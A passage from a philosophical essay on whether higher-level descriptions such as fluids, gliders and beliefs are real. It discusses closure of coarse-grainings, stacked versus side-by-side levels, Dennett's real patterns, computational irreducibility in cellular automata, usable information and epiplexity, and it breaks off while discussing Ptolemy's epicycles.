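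Hoel's complaint about closure is that a closed level can be a valid summary of the lower one and still contribute nothing to his score. This happens in the original three-state chain, which scores 0.14 in full but only 0.12 at the closed level made by merging A and B. A level can also score high without being closed. Jansma and Hoel do not require their levels to be closed, and report that checking for closure made no significant difference to their results. That may be true of the systems they studied, but a level that is not closed has no law of its own that correctly predicts the next step for every microstate. A high score for such a level describes an average over experiments, which may be a poor guide to what the system will do next.

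### Does closure depend on the observer?

Wallace's test of usefulness left it unclear whether a pattern's reality depended on somebody's purposes. Closure is clearer in this respect, because once someone has specified a coarse-graining, the dynamics determine whether it gives a closed level. A and B both move to C with probability 0.2, even if nobody cares about C, nobody has thought of merging A and B, or everybody would prefer to merge B and C. An observer can be wrong about whether a level is closed and can find out by experiment.

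Liu and Zhang define emergence as an improvement in some specified attribute under a specified coarse-graining, and conclude that it depends on the observer. Searching for the best coarse-graining only partly removes this dependence, because someone still has to decide what "best" means. In their example, reducing a polygon from 81 corners to 9 can improve two measures of its symmetry, or improve one and worsen the other, so whether the simpler polygon is better may depend on which kind of symmetry one cares about. This dependence affects closure much less than it affects Hoel's claim that a higher level can be better, because closure does not rank levels by how good they are.

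Even so, not every closed level deserves attention. In a deterministic world, we could group the microstates of the box by whether a particular atom touches the left-hand wall exactly a thousand times in the box's entire history, past and future. This level is closed because a box never changes groups. But to find out which group the box is in, we would have to solve the equations for all the atoms, as with the shifting definition of "red". Carroll and Parola's distinction between simple and complicated maps helps here, as does Millhouse's suggestion that patterns which need a complicated interpretation are less real. The maps that give density and temperature are short, and an instrument can apply them without knowing the future.

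Closure therefore supplies part of what Dennett's theory lacked. A glider is worth tracking and the total mass in every third cell is not, because the rules governing the cells or atoms give only the glider a simple law of its own. This is a fact about the lower level as much as the higher one, so even someone who believed that only atoms exist would have to accept it. They could still refuse to say that the fluid exists, since closure is defined only in terms of states, maps and laws. But they could not call the fluid's law merely a convenient way of talking, because most ways of talking about atoms have no such law.

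One system may also have several closed levels that cannot all be ranked from finer to coarser. Rosas and colleagues describe a machine made up of two machines that run independently. The state of each is a closed level of the whole, and neither is a coarse-graining of the other.

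## Are levels stacked, or do they describe the world side by side?

Levels are usually pictured as a stack. Things at each level consist of things from the level below, as cells consist of molecules, and the higher description has to agree with the lower one. Closed levels that cannot be ranked as higher and lower do not fit this picture. On the rival picture, descriptions lie side by side. Each is tested directly against observations of the world, and how the descriptions relate to one another is a separate question.

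### Six layers

Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam gave the classic account of stacked levels in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958). Their six levels, from the bottom up, are elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. One science "micro-reduces" another if it studies the parts of the other's objects and explains every observation the other explains, at least as systematically. These reductions can be chained, so nobody has to explain psychology directly from particles. Neurons might explain behaviour, biochemistry the neurons, and atomic physics the molecules. Oppenheim and Putnam thought it "utopian" to expect a major theory to skip a level. They proposed the programme as a reasonable working hypothesis and did not claim that it would succeed.

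They also tied each level to the vocabulary that scientists normally use for it, because otherwise reduction would be too easy. Someone could define "Tran" as the property of being an atom of a transparent substance, and explain water's transparency by saying that its atoms are all Tran.

The scheme requires everything above the lowest level to divide completely into things from the level just below. Animals don't divide completely into cells, since more than half of human blood is plasma, which is mostly water and lies outside any cell. Miller (2024), in *Looking for Levels*, cites many biological counter-examples from Angela Potochnik and Brian McGill, but thinks the requirement was unnecessarily strict. Geologists still identify layers of rock where layers that are not normally adjacent touch. Likewise, plasma is no reason to doubt that cells are at a higher level than molecules.

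The box of fluid is harder to fit into a stack of levels. Oppenheim and Putnam place an object at the highest level whose members it divides into with nothing left over, so a phone booth belongs with the molecules. By the same rule, a litre of water belongs at the same level as a single water molecule, and molten iron, which has no molecules, belongs with the atoms. Their stack therefore has no fluid level. The fluid description covers the same matter as the molecular one in less detail, and ranking wholes above their parts doesn't capture that difference.

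Size does not match the layers either. Franklin (2021), in *How the Reductionist Should Respond to the Multiscale Argument*, takes an example from Potochnik. An oak and a squirrel are both organisms, but the oak is about a hundred times taller. In some years oaks produce all their seeds in one burst, a trait that evolved because animals eat the seeds. One squirrel eats too few to have had this effect, but a population of squirrels eats enough, and biologists usually put populations a level above single organisms. Kim gives a different example, an android with a mind but no biology, which belongs with people if we sort things by their abilities but not if we sort them by what they consist of.

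Miller replies that size is only a rough guide to level, as depth is to the age of rock. Geologists define layers by features such as fossils and magnetism, and a fault can leave one layer at two depths. This is fair, but something other than size then has to define the levels, and the obvious candidates in biology conflict. Miller points out that red blood cells keep their internal conditions stable but have no genes, while mitochondria, which are only parts of cells, have their own genetic lineage.

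Kim argued that if reductions are cumulative, a completed physics could explain everything the higher-level sciences explain, so it is unclear why the levels in between should matter. Miller agrees that on Oppenheim and Putnam's account, levels exist only to the extent that reduction fails. But this does not apply to closed levels, because deriving a fluid's law from its atoms does not stop the fluid's present state from predicting its future.

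### Peaks and local levels

William Wimsatt suggested in 1976 that predictability could show where the levels are. On a graph with size along the bottom and the regularity of things' behaviour up the side, levels would be peaks, sizes at which things behave more predictably than slightly larger or smaller things do. Wimsatt drew graphs for one world with sharp peaks, one with hardly any, and one he thought resembled ours, with a high peak at single atoms followed by lower, broader ones.

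This makes the existence of levels an empirical question, but nobody has tested the conjecture, and it is unclear how to measure predictability across such different things. We might use the gap between what a level's own state predicts and what the microstate predicts, since it does not depend on anybody's skill. But to draw the graph, we would also have to choose a coarse-graining at each size, and Jansma and Hoel emphasise that the number of possible coarse-grainings is astronomical. They suspect that only a small subset, including those the sciences use, explain a system well. If so, there may be peaks among coarse-grainings, but not necessarily along a scale of sizes.

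The philosopher Carl Craver rejects the idea of a single hierarchy of levels for all of nature. On his account, levels exist within a particular mechanism, and a part's activity is at a lower level than the whole's if it contributes to what the whole does. When a rat learns its way round a maze, changes in its synapses contribute to the learning, and the movement of ions contributes to those changes. The rat's fur is also part of the rat, but it isn't in this hierarchy because it doesn't contribute to the learning. A puffin's heart is not at a lower level than an elephant, because it is not part of an elephant. *Levels of Organization* similarly argues that brains and glaciers each have their own hierarchy.

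The drawback is that Craver can say when two things are at different levels but not, in any positive sense, when they are at the same one. *No Levels, No Problems* (2022) argues that neuroscientists could therefore drop the word "level" and talk only of composition and scale. *Defending Levels* recommends keeping several distinct senses of the word, while *What's to Gain by Letting Go of Levels* would keep only a few narrow uses. Dropping the word would still leave the question of whether fluids are real, because coarse-graining and closure can both be defined without saying which things share a level.

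### Cracks in a steel rail

Some models draw on several scales at once, and philosophers including Robert Batterman and Julia Bursten have used them to argue against reduction. Franklin discusses the steel in railway tracks. If engineers treated a rail as a perfectly regular lattice of atoms, they would expect it to be far more brittle than it is. Real steel contains dislocations, irregularities in the lattice that can move through the metal. When something strikes the rail, the moving dislocations absorb energy that might otherwise break the bonds between atoms. But they cannot pass through structures of cementite, an iron compound, which appear at a scale of 10 to 50 micrometres, and steel can be brittle where these structures block them. To predict whether a rail will crack, engineers need information from the nanometre to the centimetre scale.

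Franklin accepts that scaling up from a small, regular piece of lattice gives the wrong answer. But he argues that the atoms still explain why dislocations are the right things to track. The width of a dislocation depends on a balance between two forces, one that pulls misplaced atoms back into line and one that spreads the distortion out. A standard model also gives the stress needed to move a dislocation:

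σ = [2μ / (1 − ν)] × exp[−2πd / (b(1 − ν))],

where μ and ν are elastic constants of the material, d is the distance between the planes of atoms that slide past each other, and b is the size of the slip. The ratio d/b matters most. If ν is 0.3, a typical value for a metal, raising the ratio from 1 to 1.5 reduces the stress about ninetyfold. The ratio is high in metals, so dislocations move easily. In ceramics it is low, and the material breaks first. Most other details of the atoms' arrangement make little difference, and the model shows why.

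Franklin's explanation falls short of a full derivation. He admits that some of the numbers may come from experiments or from models at other scales, and that he has not extended the explanation to the whole rail. But it still answers the claim that mixing scales rules out reduction, because the atoms can explain why a model works even if nobody could have built the model by starting from them.

The idea that levels are stacked is harder to defend. Franklin notes that people usually expect a level to explain most of what happens on it, to cover a narrow range of sizes, and not to divide things up in a way that conflicts with other levels. A level that explained the brittleness of steel would have to run from nanometres to centimetres, and it would group things differently from a level that explained how steel conducts heat. He concludes that levels are "either everywhere or nowhere". Closed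 levels meet the first expectation but need not meet the other two. There are a great many closed levels, as Franklin warns, but far fewer have a simple coarse-graining.

### Money and other kinds

Another argument against the stack is that economics and physics classify things differently. In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) considers Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If coins with the same face value contain different amounts of silver, people spend the coins with less silver and hoard the others. Every exchange of money is a physical event, but some involve strings of shell beads, some banknotes and some signing a cheque. A physical description of them all would be a long list of unrelated items, including every kind of money that people could have used but never did. Physics has no laws about the items on such a list as a group. Fodor concludes that money is a natural kind,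 meaning a class of things that a science has laws about, in economics but not in physics.

Jerry Fodor thought that sciences like economics and psychology exist because of how the world is organised, not because particles are too small to see. He thought that even if brains were on the outside of our heads, neurologists would need psychology to know what to look for in them.

One objection is that if each item on the list obeys a physical law, the whole list must too. Fodor answers that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrate and friction produces heat, but nobody would call it a law that either sunlight on plants or friction produces either carbohydrate or heat. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why beads and banknotes should obey the same economic law. Fodor allows that a lower-level science might explain this by showing that different physical events have the same relevant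 effects. For example, states A and B in the three-state chain behave differently but are equally likely to move to C. Fodor's argument therefore rules out matching each higher-level kind with a single physical kind, but not Franklin's sort of reduction.

Fodor placed the vocabularies of the sciences side by side, but he still thought the sciences were related. He held that every event any of them describes is a physical event, and that lower levels, ultimately physics, explain the exceptions to higher-level laws. For example, someone who fully intends to stay awake may fall asleep for reasons that interest a physiologist but not a psychologist. Economists could avoid exceptions by giving each physical form of money its own laws, but then they could say nothing general about money.

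### Is any level privileged?

Denis Noble, in *Biophysics and systems biology*, argues for a more thorough equality of levels, in which no level of a biological system has causal priority over the others. In a heart cell, for example, ions flowing through channels affect the voltage across the membrane, and the voltage in turn affects which channels open. A model that included only one of these influences would not produce a heartbeat. *The principles of systems biology* lists eight principles and treats Noble's claim as the main one, from which the others follow.

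*Biological Relativity Requires Circular Causality but Not Symmetry of Causation* makes the more cautious claim that no level is privileged *a priori*. In that paper, upward causation means the interactions of the parts, which a model's differential equations describe. Downward causation means that the higher level sets many of the starting and boundary conditions for those equations. The two kinds of causation are therefore different, even if a model needs both.

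Ellis extends Noble's principle to engineering as well as biology, with nine levels from particle physics to the natural environment. Each level has an effective theory, which reliably relates starting conditions to outcomes at the same level, and he infers that all levels are equally valid as levels of causation. He adds that Luu and Meißner, who reject his claims about strong emergence, agree with him here.

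If "equally valid" means that every level has reliable laws, Ellis is describing something close to closure, and the claim is reasonable. But levels can all have reliable laws without depending on one another equally. The voltage across a heart cell's membrane comes from the arrangement of its ions, so the state of every atom in the heart determines the voltage, which itself barely constrains the state of the atoms.

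In *Levels*, List (2019) defines a system of levels in a way that preserves this asymmetry without requiring every level to be above or below every other. The system consists of a set of levels and some supervenience maps between them, each taking the possible states of the world at one level to those at another. Any two successive maps combine into a third, every level maps to itself, and there is at most one map from any level to any other. A level is higher than another if it supervenes on the other and not vice versa.

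This definition doesn't require every pair of levels to be comparable. Biological and geological facts presumably both supervene on physical ones, but not on each other. In the box of fluid, the density and the temperature both supervene on the atoms, but not on each other. Levels can therefore branch, and the branches can meet when a higher level supervenes on both. A list of which players scored in a football match fixes the final score, and so does a list of the minutes in which each team scored, but neither list fixes the other.

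The definition does not guarantee a lowest level either, since each level might supervene on a finer one without end. List points out that mathematicians could always add a hypothetical bottom level to such a system, but this would not show that nature has one. Without a lowest level, there would be no single physical level on which everything else supervened, although every level could still supervene on some physical level.

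### Two pictures in one diagram

Carroll and Parola use a diagram that includes both pictures. It is a triangle with the possible states of the world at one corner, those of the lower-level theory at another and those of the higher-level theory at the third. One side is the coarse-graining that leads from the lower-level theory to the higher-level one, as in the stack. The other two sides relate each theory separately to the world, as in the side-by-side picture. They draw these two sides separately because the higher-level theory may describe some states of the world well when the lower-level theory does not. For instance, physicists use a relativistic version of fluid mechanics to describe the quark-gluon plasma produced in particle colliders, even though the plasma contains no atoms. The plasma still depends on something smaller, but not on the lower level that Wallace chose for his box.

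The triangle also helps to explain how Wallace differs from Ladyman and Ross, though all three count tigers and fluids as real patterns. Wallace relates the objects of a higher level to those of a lower one, so a tiger is a pattern in the behaviour of cells or molecules. This can explain why zoology works, but it leaves the deepest known objects with nothing to be patterns in. Ladyman and Ross relate the objects of each theory to phenomena at that theory's own level, so tigers and electrons both qualify through what they allow us to predict. This treats every level alike, but Ladyman and Ross need to say more about why theories at different levels agree so well about the same tiger. The two accounts start from different sides of the triangle, and we can accept one side without rejecting the others.

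### When the levels disagree about temperature

Nineteenth-century physicists used Newtonian mechanics to calculate how much heat is needed to warm a gas. A nitrogen molecule has two atoms and can move, rotate and vibrate. If heat is shared equally among all these motions, warming 28 grams of nitrogen by one degree at constant volume should take about 29 joules. Experiments at room temperature give about 21. The measurements were right and the mechanics was wrong, although on a strict version of the stack the lower level should have corrected the higher one. Quantum mechanics later explained the difference, which arises because the vibrations take up hardly any heat at room temperature.

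More often, the higher level fails. Inside a strong shock wave, the state of a gas changes over the distance a molecule travels in only a few collisions. The molecules' speeds vary more along the wave's direction than across it. We can still average them to get a temperature, but the usual fluid equations no longer predict the flow accurately. Boltzmann's equation, which describes the whole distribution of velocities, still works.

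In such cases the lower-level description usually still holds, because the fluid equations depend on conditions that the laws of molecular motion don't require. Each small region must contain many molecules, and they must collide often enough to even out their motions before conditions change. The laws of molecular motion can fail too, as they did for nitrogen, but physicists then found the explanation at a still lower level. Measurements of heat had shown that the theory of molecules was wrong, but not how to correct it.

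An observation can count against a theory at any level, so the side-by-side picture better describes how theories are tested. The stacked picture is better at describing how their failures are explained, because a lower-level theory can usually explain why a higher-level one fails, and the reverse is rare.

Whether we picture levels as stacked or side by side affects what evidence we should ask for, but not whether a level is real. A fluid can depend on its atoms and still exist, and the theory of phlogiston was tested directly against observation even though phlogiston does not exist. As for evidence, a strict version of the stacked picture would have required physicists in 1850 to suspend judgement about temperature until they had a successful theory of atoms. They were right not to wait, because they could already measure temperature in several ways and use it to predict how engines would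 behave. The later derivation of temperature from molecules gave the concept further support and showed where it would stop working.

*From Grounding to Stabilisation* (2026) proposes asking how stable temperature and entropy remain when the microscopic details or the coarse-graining change, instead of whether they "really exist". This is a good test of how far we can rely on a description, and supporters of either picture could adopt it. But stability comes in degrees, and it is not clear that existence does. A tiny droplet's temperature fluctuates more than a lake's but is no less real.

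## Whose accuracy counts when every predictor is limited?

Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot in a series like the ones in his frames. Jones bets on plain bar code and accepts that many dots will be noise. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes, but his pattern is harder to apply. Brown boasts that his pattern is more real and that Jones's is a mere appearance. Jones answers that he is getting just as rich, because his bets take so little work that he can place more of them.

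The arithmetic supports Jones. Suppose Jones is wrong 25% of the time and Brown 5%, and every bet pays even money. Each man stakes the share of his money that makes it grow fastest, which is half for Jones and nine-tenths for Brown. On average, their money doubles 1 − H(p) times per bet, where p is the error rate and H is the binary entropy used earlier to count the bits in a frame. Jones therefore needs 5.3 bets to double his money, and Brown needs 1.4. If Jones works out each bet in one minute and Brown takes four, Jones doubles his money slightly sooner.

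A predictor therefore has to balance errors against the length of the description and the amount of computation. Dennett thinks evolution has made this trade-off in our senses. In an example he takes from Wimsatt, an insect-eating bird tracks insects one at a time, while an anteater averages over the area where the ants are. Scientists make the trade-off deliberately when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's, or treat everyone in a market as perfectly rational.

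What is real need not depend on who is predicting. Gładziejewski points out that whether a description compresses the data is not up to the observer, although which compression is best depends on the observer's goals and limits. The time Jones has affects which pattern he should use, but not how often either pattern fails. If the two men bet against each other whenever they disagreed about a dot, Brown would win at least five times out of six. Jones's pattern would still predict the dots better than chance, and Brown's pattern includes most of it.

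### Two readings of Ella

In Dennett's harder case, Jones and Brown each predict what a woman called Ella will do, using their own accounts of her beliefs and desires. The accounts agree in outline but not in every detail. Each man is sometimes wrong, for instance about whether she will order the steak or the lobster, and neither can find any regularity in his errors that would help him improve. Dennett concludes that both patterns may be equally real, that no deeper fact decides between them, and that the choice is "up to the observer". He thinks this could hold even when they disagree about something as serious as whether she will take her own life.

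Suppose each account is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions, and the two disagree on 10% of them. Someone who bet only when the accounts agreed would be right about 94% of the time, so the part they share has better support than either account as a whole. On the questions where they disagree, each does no better than a coin toss, so by Dennett's standard of beating chance, neither has found a pattern there. His conclusion is stronger when a question has many possible answers, because both accounts can then beat chance even where they conflict. But in either case, the success rates are facts about Ella and the two accounts, and the observer does not choose them.

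### Twenty digits, twenty steps

Jones could have adopted Brown's pattern if he had been willing to do the work. Some limits are much harder to overcome. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, discard anything before the point, and repeat. Mathematicians call this the doubling map and write it

x → 2x mod 1.

The values after 0.8125 are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.5. In binary, these four numbers are 0.1101, 0.101, 0.01 and 0.1, so each step deletes the first digit after the point and moves the others one place to the left. Someone who knows the first 20 binary digits of the starting number knows it to within about a millionth, but they lose one digit per step. After 20 steps they know nothing about where the number is. To forecast 40 steps, they would need to know the starting number to within a trillionth.

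Long-run frequencies, however, are easy to predict. For almost every starting number, the sequence spends a quarter of its time between 0 and ¼, and a quarter in any other interval of that length. There are exceptions, such as ⅓, which alternates with ⅔ forever. A forecaster with 20 digits can say how often the number will be below ½ in the next million steps, but not whether it will be below ½ on the thirtieth. Someone who knew every digit could answer both questions, and would agree with the forecaster about the first.

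Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, found the same contrast in an experiment. They used the Lorenz system, three simple equations whose solutions trace a butterfly shape and in which small errors grow exponentially. They trained a language model to predict the system's state so far ahead that some 43 binary digits of information about the start would have been lost, though the model began with only ten. Knowing the starting state made almost no difference to its predictions, but the model did learn how likely the system is to be in each region of the butterfly.

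*Prediction*, a 2010 paper, notes that each of the roughly 10²⁵ air molecules in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. A molecule of air travels about 200 times its own width between collisions, so each collision multiplies a small error in its path at least a hundredfold. Following a molecule through fifty collisions, which take less than ten billionths of a second, would require knowing the starting positions and velocities to a hundred decimal places. Quantum mechanics doesn't allow molecules to have positions and velocities that precise. Yet the reading on a cheap thermometer is a good forecast of the office's temperature a minute from now.

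### When there is no short cut

Chaos limits forecasters who don't know exactly how a system started. Stephen Wolfram drew attention to another obstacle, which would remain even if they knew. He calls a process computationally irreducible if no method of finding its state after a million steps is much quicker than working through them all. A lone glider in the Game of Life is reducible, because a single multiplication gives its position after 4,000 steps. Wolfram suspected that irreducible processes are common in nature, and that this is why scientists find complex systems so hard to understand.

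In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether an irreducible system might still be predictable at a higher level. They studied elementary cellular automata, which are simpler than the Game of Life. Each is a line of black or white cells, and a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered 0 to 255.

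Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the line into blocks of N cells and looked for a way to turn each block into a single coarse cell. They required exact closure, with N steps of the original rule matching one step of some new rule, and they required the coarse-graining to discard something. They succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of these that swap left with right, black with white, or both. They did not know whether those rules have no such coarse-graining or their computers were too slow to find one.

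Rule 146 is their best example. It makes a cell black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black, and the result looks random. Group the cells in threes and call a group black only if all three cells are. The groups then follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black. A solid run of black groups loses one group from each end at every coarse step, so a run of 100 disappears after 50 steps. Predicting this doesn't require following the individual cells. Changing a few cells at the start can alter the fine detail over unlimited space and time while leaving the behaviour of the groups exactly the same.

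The total of 240 makes the result sound stronger than it is, because a coarse-graining may simplify very little. For rule 110, which can carry out any computation and is the only elementary rule that anyone had proved irreducible, Israeli and Goldenfeld could merge the 64 possible six-cell blocks into 63 coarse states. That level is closed but hardly easier to predict. They also found a coarse-graining of rule 110 to rule 0, under which everything turns white and stays white. It works because rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010. If we count a block as black only when it contains that sequence, every block will be white after the first step. Song and Grochow (2020) explain in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* that a coarse-graining to rule 0 amounts to finding a block that never occurs. *Prediction* goes too far when it cites this result to show that rule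 110 becomes relatively simple and predictable at the right level.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, gives a better case from outside the elementary rules. Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik had designed an automaton with 14 colours that can imitate every other cellular automaton, but they left some entries in its rule table open. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in by letting the cell keep its colour. They could then group the cells in pairs and obtain a coarse automaton with four states in which nothing ever changes. It represents three kinds of lasting structure and omits everything else. Anyone can therefore predict where those structures will be in a million steps, but most of what the original automaton computes remains as hard to predict as before.

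Searching for such levels takes so much computation that a closed level may exist for years before anyone can find it. There are 2¹²⁸ ways to sort the 128 possible seven-cell blocks into black and white, and Song and Grochow calculate that checking them one by one, at a thousandth of a second each, would take about 10²⁷ years. Their faster algorithm discards a whole family of candidates once one member breaks the closure condition. Running on an ordinary laptop, it covered blocks of up to seven cells and found 56 further coarse-grainings between elementary rules.

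Israeli and Goldenfeld say that the choice of a higher-level description is both subjective and dictated by the system. The system determines which coarse-grainings work, and an observer chooses among them according to their interests. This also describes Jones and Brown well.

### Information that a predictor can use

Ordinary information theory ignores the cost of computation. An encrypted letter contains as much information about the sender's plans as the original does, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that takes the reader's limits into account. They begin with a set V of the models that a predictor is able to use. The usable information that X gives about Y is

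I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average number of bits that any model in V needs to encode Y without X as input, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average when X is given as input. The difference measures how much X helps models in V predict Y.

Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and Y is whether the coins match. The pair of results gives one bit of information about Y. But if V contains only models that look at one of the coins, the usable information is zero, because one coin alone gives no information about Y. If somebody compares the coins and writes down "same" or "different", the usable information rises to one bit. In ordinary information theory, processing a message can never increase the information it gives about something else, but processing can increase usable information, as decrypting a letter does.

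Coarse-graining is a kind of processing too. Aaronson's objection to Hoel assumed that anyone who knows the microstate can work out the macrostate, but a limited predictor may be unable to do so. An engineer given every atom's position and velocity would learn less of use about the flow in the box than one given a map of its density, pressure, temperature and velocity. So a higher level can be more informative than the lower one for limited predictors. If V contains every possible model, usable information becomes ordinary information and this advantage disappears.

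*Mecha-nudges for Machines*, a 2026 paper that uses the measure, calls it an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information". Its value depends on the predictor, as speed depends on the frame of reference, but once we specify the predictor, the value is not a matter of opinion.

Finzi and colleagues think usable information leaves out two things. It limits the time a predictor spends using a model but not the time spent finding it, and it measures how unpredictable the data remain, not how much structure the predictor has had to learn. They call that structure epiplexity. Their definition modifies the principle of minimum description length by allowing only programs that finish within a time limit T. Among these, they choose the program P that makes

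|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

as small as possible, where |P| is the program's length in bits and P(X) is the probability it assigns to the data. The epiplexity is |P|, and the second term is the time-bounded entropy, which is whatever still looks random. For bar code with 25% noise, these are roughly the forty bits that state the rule and the 730 that list the exceptions.

The division between structure and randomness can change with the observer's time limit. With unlimited time, an observer of a large enough frame could find the short program behind Dennett's noise, and most of the 730 bits per frame would disappear. Cryptographers design pseudorandom generators so that no observer can do this in any feasible time. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of such a generator has almost the highest possible time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity for observers whose computing time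 grows only moderately with the length of the data.

### Emergence as a gap between budgets

Finzi and colleagues use epiplexity to define a kind of emergence by comparing two observers of a system, one with far more computing time than the other. In the Game of Life, for example, both can predict a single step with the same short program, the game's basic rule. To predict many steps, the observer with more time can apply the rule repeatedly, while the other has to learn about gliders, blocks and what happens when they collide. A system is emergent in this sense if the extra length of the program needed by the observer with less time grows without limit as the system gets larger. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life qualifies.

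They tested the idea on rule 54, an elementary automaton with its own gliders, by training neural networks to predict its state 64 steps ahead. Some networks predicted the final state directly, while others wrote out the state at every fourth step along the way. With little compute, the direct networks did better, and their estimated epiplexity rose at first as compute increased. Beyond a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. These networks had probably learned the basic rule and were applying it repeatedly, so they no longer needed a long list of facts about gliders.

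Emergence of this kind is the difference between what predictors with two different budgets have to learn, so it vanishes for an observer with no limits. The gliders do not vanish, because the grid was the same in every run and they crossed it in the same way whether or not a network had to learn about them. Epiplexity measures how much a predictor has to learn, not how much there is to find.

Rule 54 is also unusual because its shortest description takes little enough computation to run in practice. Finzi and colleagues accept that a program simulating the basic laws of physics might describe everyday data far more briefly than any present model. But they think it would need more computation than any physically realizable observer could perform.

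### The Martians and the stockbroker

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, replies to an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose that Martians can predict everything people do by calculating the motions of particles. Where we see brokers and bids, they see swarms of particles, and they know days ahead what ink marks will appear as the closing figure of the Dow Jones index. They never need to treat anyone as having beliefs or desires. If people have beliefs only because treating them as believers helps to predict what they do, then from the Martians' point of view people seem to have no beliefs.

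Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. Countless other movements, by this broker or a different one, would have placed the same order and had just about the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see that, Dennett says, they have failed to see a real pattern. He compares them to someone who knows everything about one spark plug but hasn't noticed that plugs of other designs fit the same socket.

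He also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer her telephone. She asks her husband, who is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. This success looks like magic to the Martian, who makes the same prediction only after calculating, among much else, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision.

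Dennett himself states the obvious reply, that this shows only "our limited capacities as scientists". The Martian got the answer right too, and in more detail. Talk of wives, bosses and dinner saves effort for creatures who can't do the calculation, just as someone who knows nothing about machinery may find it handy to think that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer. In 1988 Peter Smith made a related complaint about Dennett's comparison of beliefs with centres of gravity. He wrote that it is false that the Earth and the Moon attract each other as two points, though it is near enough for many calculations. A Martian who can do the exact calculation doesn't need such approximations.

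This reply is right about what the Martians need, but Dennett's claim was about what they would be missing. The Martians' calculation covers one exact starting state, while the human's prediction covers an enormous number of them, including those in which the husband takes a different road or the shop has run out of his usual wine. Most of these states lead to a car, two people and a bottle, which is a further truth that the Martians do not state when they predict one case. They could discover truths of this kind by rerunning the calculation from different starting states. They would find that the market did the same thing if the broker dialled with his other hand or sent a telegram, but not if the order was for 50,000 shares. If they sorted the starting states by their effects on the market, as Crutchfield sorts histories into causal states, "an order for 500 shares" would be one of the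 groups. Beings with unlimited powers would find the pattern if they looked for it, so it can't be a product of human limitations.

The argument shows less about beliefs than Dennett wanted. The Martians find a group of events with similar effects, and one could accept that this group exists while doubting that anything inside the broker should be called a belief. Dennett adds that Martians who observe, theorize and make bets must already think of themselves, and of any human they bet against, as having beliefs. This seems right for Martians who talk to one another, but a machine that only calculated trajectories would not need the concept.

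### Three standards

"Accurate" could mean accurate enough for people, for any predictor that physics allows, or for an ideal predictor with complete information and unlimited computing power. The three give different verdicts on whether a pattern improves prediction:

| Pattern | People today | Any physically possible device | Ideal predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flow of a fluid | helps | helps | adds nothing |
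| A regularity that only a Martian instrument could detect | no help | helps | adds nothing |
| The secret seed behind a string of cryptographic digits | no help | no help | makes the digits predictable |

The human standard is the easiest to apply but the hardest to defend, because people differ too much from one another. Expert chess players can remember a position from a real game after a glance, while novices find it as hard to remember as randomly scattered pieces. It would be odd if the position had a structure only when an expert was looking at it. Dennett thinks it would be intolerable for something to be a believer from one observer's point of view and not from a cleverer observer's. He insists that although anyone can choose whether to treat a thing as a believer, how well that strategy works is an objective fact. Human accuracy is good evidence that a pattern exists, but it can't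 be what makes the pattern exist.

The ideal standard avoids this parochialism but rules out too much. If a level has to improve on the best possible prediction from below, no level above the lowest can qualify, and we are back with the view that only the lowest level is real. It also admits some strange things. A seed of 256 binary digits has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so if the generator is as strong as cryptographers believe, no device that lacked the seed could ever tell its output from coin tosses. An ideal predictor could simply try them all. Dennett's compression test comes close to this standard, since it counts short descriptions that nobody could find. Yet his enthusiasm for gliders depends on how much work they save, which would mean nothing to an ideal predictor. (Whether there could be a perfect model for such a predictor to use is a separate question.)

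Ladyman and Ross chose the middle standard, and it is the best of the three for deciding which levels science needs. The fluid description passes because no possible device could follow the molecules for long. But we should also compare how much computation each description takes, not just ask whether a prediction is feasible. Any laptop can predict a small Game of Life grid cell by cell, so gliders are not strictly necessary there, but using them takes far less computation. This comparison also means we don't have to say exactly how large a possible computer could be.

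Even so, physical limits do not explain why the fluid is real. If physicists discovered that unlimited computation was possible, engineers might stop using the Navier-Stokes equation, but the water in their pipes would flow exactly as before, and its present density, temperature and velocity would still be enough to predict what it did next. It is more useful to ask what an ideal predictor would find to be true than what it would need. Such a predictor would find that the fluid's macrostate almost always fixes its near future, whatever the atoms are doing in detail.

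## Can a model predict well and be wrong about what exists?

Around AD 150, Ptolemy published a model of the heavens that astronomers used for about 1,400 years. It placed a stationary Earth near the centre of the planets' orbits. Each planet moved round a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre moved round a larger circle, called the deferent. The model usually predicted a planet's position in the sky to within a degree or two, even though the Earth moves and epicycles don't exist.

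Ptolemy's model worked because a planet's direction as seen from the Earth depends on both the planet's motion round the Sun and the Earth's. For Mars, the deferent corresponds to the planet's motion and the epicycle to the Earth's. Ptolemy gave Mars an epicycle with a radius of 39.5 units and a deferent with a radius of 60, a ratio of 0.658. The ratio of the Earth's orbital radius to Mars's is 0.656.

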